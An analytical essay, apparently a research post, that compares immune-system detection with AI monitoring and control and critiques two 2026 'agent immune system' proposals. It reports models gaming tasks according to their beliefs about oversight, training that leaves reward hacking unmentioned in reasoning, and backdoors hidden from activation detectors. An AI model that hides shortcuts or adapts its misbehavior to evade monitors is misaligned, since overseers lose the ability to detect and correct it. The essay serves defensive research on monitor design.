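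Models take oversight into account. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to game a task depends causally on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability. OpenAI has published excerpts of written reasoning in which models considered whether a monitor or a hidden test would catch them. The corresponding design mistake is to measure a monitor's detection rate on models that misbehaved without taking the monitor into account, then expect the same rate on models that do take it into account.

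Many viruses make proteins that interfere with MHC display. These proteins evolved without planning, over many generations in which less successful variants died out. A capable model, however, might adjust its behavior before its first attempt, using what it has read about monitoring in general.

A model's reasoning about oversight can also help the developer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model told not to use code wondered whether anyone would know, concluded that its tool calls were visible, and decided to comply. Visible monitoring can't deter a virus. But a model's good behavior under visible monitoring reveals little about how it behaves when it believes it is unmonitored. A text monitor can also use the model's written reasoning about monitors as evidence, as long as training doesn't cause the model to stop writing it down.

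### Selection by the detector

Negative selection removes detectors that react to the body's own proteins, but it doesn't change the proteins. AI training can change the model being monitored. If an alarm lowers the model's reward, the model may learn to misbehave less, or to misbehave in ways the detector doesn't catch.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentives. An agent gains reward by completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest case, training favors breaking the rule whenever

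extra reward from breaking it > detection rate × penalty

If a violation adds 1 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 5, violations raise the expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than 20% of them. A monitor with a high average detection rate can still catch fewer than 20% of some kinds of violation, and training will reinforce those kinds.

Suppose a model commits 100 violations, half of a kind that the monitor catches 95% of the time and half of a kind that it catches 5% of the time. The monitor raises 50 alarms. If training then cuts each kind by the percentage that the monitor catches, 2.5 violations of the first kind and 47.5 of the second remain, and they set off about five alarms. Alarms have fallen by 90%, but misbehavior has fallen by only half, and the detection rate has dropped from 50% to under 10%. A developer who tracked only the number of alarms would overestimate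 how well training had worked.

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

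Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often the reasoning used terms related to hacking. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the same run. If that increase reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned. The first run was small and not part of any production model, and the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

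Penalizing a model for setting off an internal monitor could likewise make its harmful activations look more normal. Keenan and colleagues tested a backdoor that training had hidden from activation detectors, so this is possible. Developers can also select for undetected misbehavior without training on a monitor's alarms. If they train ten versions of a model and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they may get the best-behaved version or the one whose misbehavior the monitor is worst at detecting. Keeping at least one monitor out of both training and model selection would provide a more independent check.

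Baum concludes that better monitors help but do not solve the problem, because further training can make the agent better at escaping them. This argument is theoretical, and its own condition implies that training favors compliance if detection is reliable enough and the penalty large enough. Measuring the actual pressures would help, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for estimating which parts of training make a trait more common. The problem Baum describes also occurs in biology, where T cells kill the tumor cells they recognize, so the surviving cells tend to be harder to recognize.

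### Many copies with the same blind spot

MHC molecules differ greatly from person to person, because human populations carry thousands of versions of the genes for them. Two people infected with the same germ therefore display different pieces of it, called peptides, on their cells. Some germs provide few peptides to display. If a germ has only 20, and each has a 6% chance of appearing on a given person's cells, about 29% of people in a varied population will display none of them, and the other 71% can still respond. If everyone had the same MHC molecules, the average protection would be the same, but there would be a 29% chance that nobody could respond.

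A developer may run a million copies of one model and watch them all with the same monitors, like a population whose members all have the same immune defenses. If a kind of misbehavior escapes detection in one copy, it will probably escape in all of them. A large deployment gives the monitors more chances to catch misbehavior they sometimes miss, but this doesn't help with misbehavior they can't detect at all.

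Developers could imitate MHC variety by giving different groups of model copies different monitors, such as ones that read different layers or features. MHC variety protects a population because some individuals survive, whereas varied monitors would give developers an early warning. If one group's monitors detect a new problem, developers can search the other groups for it. Repair is also faster when copies are identical, because a detector that works on one should work on all of them. A person who recovers from an infection can't simply pass their T cells to everyone else.

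### Errors that evolution tolerates

The immune system does not delete every self-reactive T cell, and in some people the remaining ones cause disease. *Incidence, prevalence, and co-occurrence of autoimmune disorders over time and by age, sex, and socioeconomic status* (Conrad, Misra and colleagues, 2023) used the health records of 22 million people in the UK and found that 19 autoimmune diseases together affect about 10% of the population (13% of women and 7% of men). *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States using electronic health record data* (Abend, He and colleagues, 2025) put the US figure at 4.6%. The studies used different lists of diseases and kinds of records, so the gap does not show that the diseases are twice as common in the UK.

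Both figures count people with a disease, not mistaken reactions, so neither is a false positive rate in the sense used for monitors. If each of a person's 300 billion T cells inspected one other cell a day, they would make about 100 trillion inspections a year, yet most people never develop an autoimmune disease. The immune system is therefore very accurate per inspection, but a monitoring system that permanently damaged 5% to 10% of the deployments it protected would still be unacceptable.

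Natural selection favors genes that lead to more descendants, even if those genes also cause illness. The MHC type HLA-B27 slows HIV infection but greatly increases the risk of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Diseases that mostly appear after people have had children have little effect on which genes survive. Infections also kill millions of people each year, but a species can survive those losses.

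An AI developer may be unable to accept even one severe miss. If a model makes 100 attempts at something catastrophic and the monitors catch each with 99% probability, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a detection rate of 99.99%, and no internal monitor tested so far has been shown to come close. Copying the immune system's balance between misses and false alarms along with its mechanisms would therefore be a mistake. For catastrophic actions, developers need safeguards that don't depend on detection, such as denying the model access to the systems it would need.

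The body does not rely on detection alone, because skin and mucus keep most germs out. Developers can make false alarms less harmful than they are in the body. An activated T cell may destroy healthy tissue, but an AI alarm can pause a task until someone has reviewed it. Developers can therefore accept many more false alarms for actions that could do severe damage than for routine work.

### Banu's agent immune system

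Two 2026 proposals apply immune ideas directly to AI agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* describes Operon, a software framework for building agents that includes two separate mechanisms under the heading of immunity.

Operon's provenance labels record whether each message came from the user, a tool, a retrieved document or the agent itself. The software assigns the label based on the channel the message arrived through, regardless of its content. A gate then blocks any action that requires more trust than the label provides. Banu proves that rewording a message can't raise its trust level, assuming the attacker can't change the channel. The proof doesn't cover attacks through a trusted channel, such as a compromised tool, or text that misleads the agent without triggering the gate.

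Provenance labels, which record where data came from, are useful, but they don't detect anomalies, and comparing them to immunity is misleading. Banu likens them to MHC molecules, but those display a piece of a cell's contents for T cells to check, whereas provenance labels work because they ignore content. By default, Operon also treats the agent's own output as untrusted and doesn't let it authorize an irreversible action. This rule is sensible for AI control, but it is nearly the opposite of the immune system's tolerance of the body's own cells. Security engineers have used similar labels, called integrity levels, since the 1970s.

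The other mechanism is an anomaly detector. It builds a profile of an agent's normal behavior from features such as response times, vocabulary, confidence and error rates. It flags the agent only if the agent's behavior departs from this profile and there is a second sign of trouble, such as a failed test question, repeated anomalies or a report from a person. This requirement copies the two signals that T cells need to activate.

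In simulations, the detector caught every compromised agent, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. But the simulation created compromised agents by shifting the same features the detector measures, so a high score was likely. Banu says these tests check whether the mechanism works as designed, not how well it would perform in practice. Even with these rates, if one case in 10,000 were bad, only about 2.4% of alarms would be real.

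*Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026) reports a test on a real model, Gemma 4 27B. The detector built its profile from ten normal answers to questions about Python. It then caught 20% of the responses to prompts that demanded an odd style, such as all capital letters, and flagged none of the 15 normal responses. With so few normal responses, the true false positive rate could be as high as 18%, even if the responses were independent. An odd writing style is also a poor stand-in for misbehavior. The test scored each prompt separately, so repeated anomalies could not serve as the second signal, and all the detections relied on the test questions. Banu also did not compare the detector with a simpler one, a comparison that Stibor's critique of negative selection showed to be essential.

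### A quorum against a fairer vote

Banu did run such comparisons for other parts of Operon. One tested a quorum modeled on bacteria, which release signaling molecules and change their behavior when enough accumulate. Each simulated agent contributed a suspicion score, old scores faded, and an alarm went off if the total passed a threshold. The quorum detected the problem 87% of the time when 8 of 20 agents were compromised, and it raised no false alarms when all were normal. Letting any single agent raise the alarm caught everything but gave false alarms up to 18% of the time, while a majority vote caught almost nothing.

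The majority vote was bound to fail, because 8 agents out of 20 are not a majority. In Banu's simulation, a normal agent votes for an alarm about 1% of the time and a compromised one about 98% of the time. A fairer alternative would require four votes out of 20. If the agents' scores are independent, this rule would catch nearly every case and give a false alarm in about 0.004% of checks. It is simpler than the bacterial rule and detects more, so the experiment does not show that the biological design was worth its complexity.

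Operon's most reliable protection in the tests on a real model was a mechanism that Banu calls DNA repair. It compares an agent's stored settings with a saved copy and restores any that have changed. It detected and repaired every corruption that Banu introduced. The mechanism is a form of integrity checking, which critics once recommended over negative selection for protecting files.

### The six-layer proposal

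*Agent-Native Immune System* proposes a broader design but reports no experiments. Its six layers cover, in order, secure hardware and sandboxing, fixed rules, defenses generated in response to new attacks, checks on communication between agents, and the sharing of defenses. The generated defenses, called vaccines, may be rules or changes to the model. One kind of vaccine is a steering vector, which the system adds to the model's activations to push them away from patterns associated with harmful prompts.

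The paper borrows most clearly from biology in its test on benign behavior, called the Thymus Simulator. A vaccine passes if it blocks less than a set share of that behavior, typically 1% to 5%. That limit is far too high when misbehavior is rare, because nearly all the alarms would be false. These vaccines can also block actions outright, so their mistakes would interrupt work before any review.

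Copying the body by placing defenses inside the agent could do harm. In the design, the agent audits its own reasoning and proposes changes to its own safeguards. Immune cells can safely be part of the body because they share its genes and depend on its survival. An untrusted model may have no comparable incentive to catch its own misbehavior, so AI control needs monitors that the model can't alter. Vaccines that change the model's activations could also invalidate the thresholds of probes that read those activations.

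The paper also borrows equations for the spread of disease, with agents in place of people. They don't quite work, because agents whose protection wears off disappear from the model instead of becoming susceptible again. The paper does not fit the equations to data or use them to choose any part of the design.

Most of the main components in the two proposals have familiar equivalents:

| Component | Biological name | Familiar equivalent |
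|---|---|---|
| Labels showing where a message came from (Banu) | MHC display | Integrity levels in access control |
| Comparing settings with a saved copy (Banu) | DNA repair | Checksums and backups |
| Requiring two signs of trouble (Banu) | T-cell activation | Confirming an alarm before acting |
| Isolating the agent (*Agent-Native Immune System*) | Barrier immunity | Sandboxing |
| Testing defenses on benign behavior (*Agent-Native Immune System*) | Thymus | Measuring false positives before release |
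| Sending new defenses to other agents (*Agent-Native Immune System*) | Collective immunity | Antivirus updates |

Components with familiar equivalents can still be useful, and biology may have helped the designers think of combining them. But neither proposal generates a large random repertoire of detectors or uses immunology's quantitative results on how many detectors are needed and how broad they should be.
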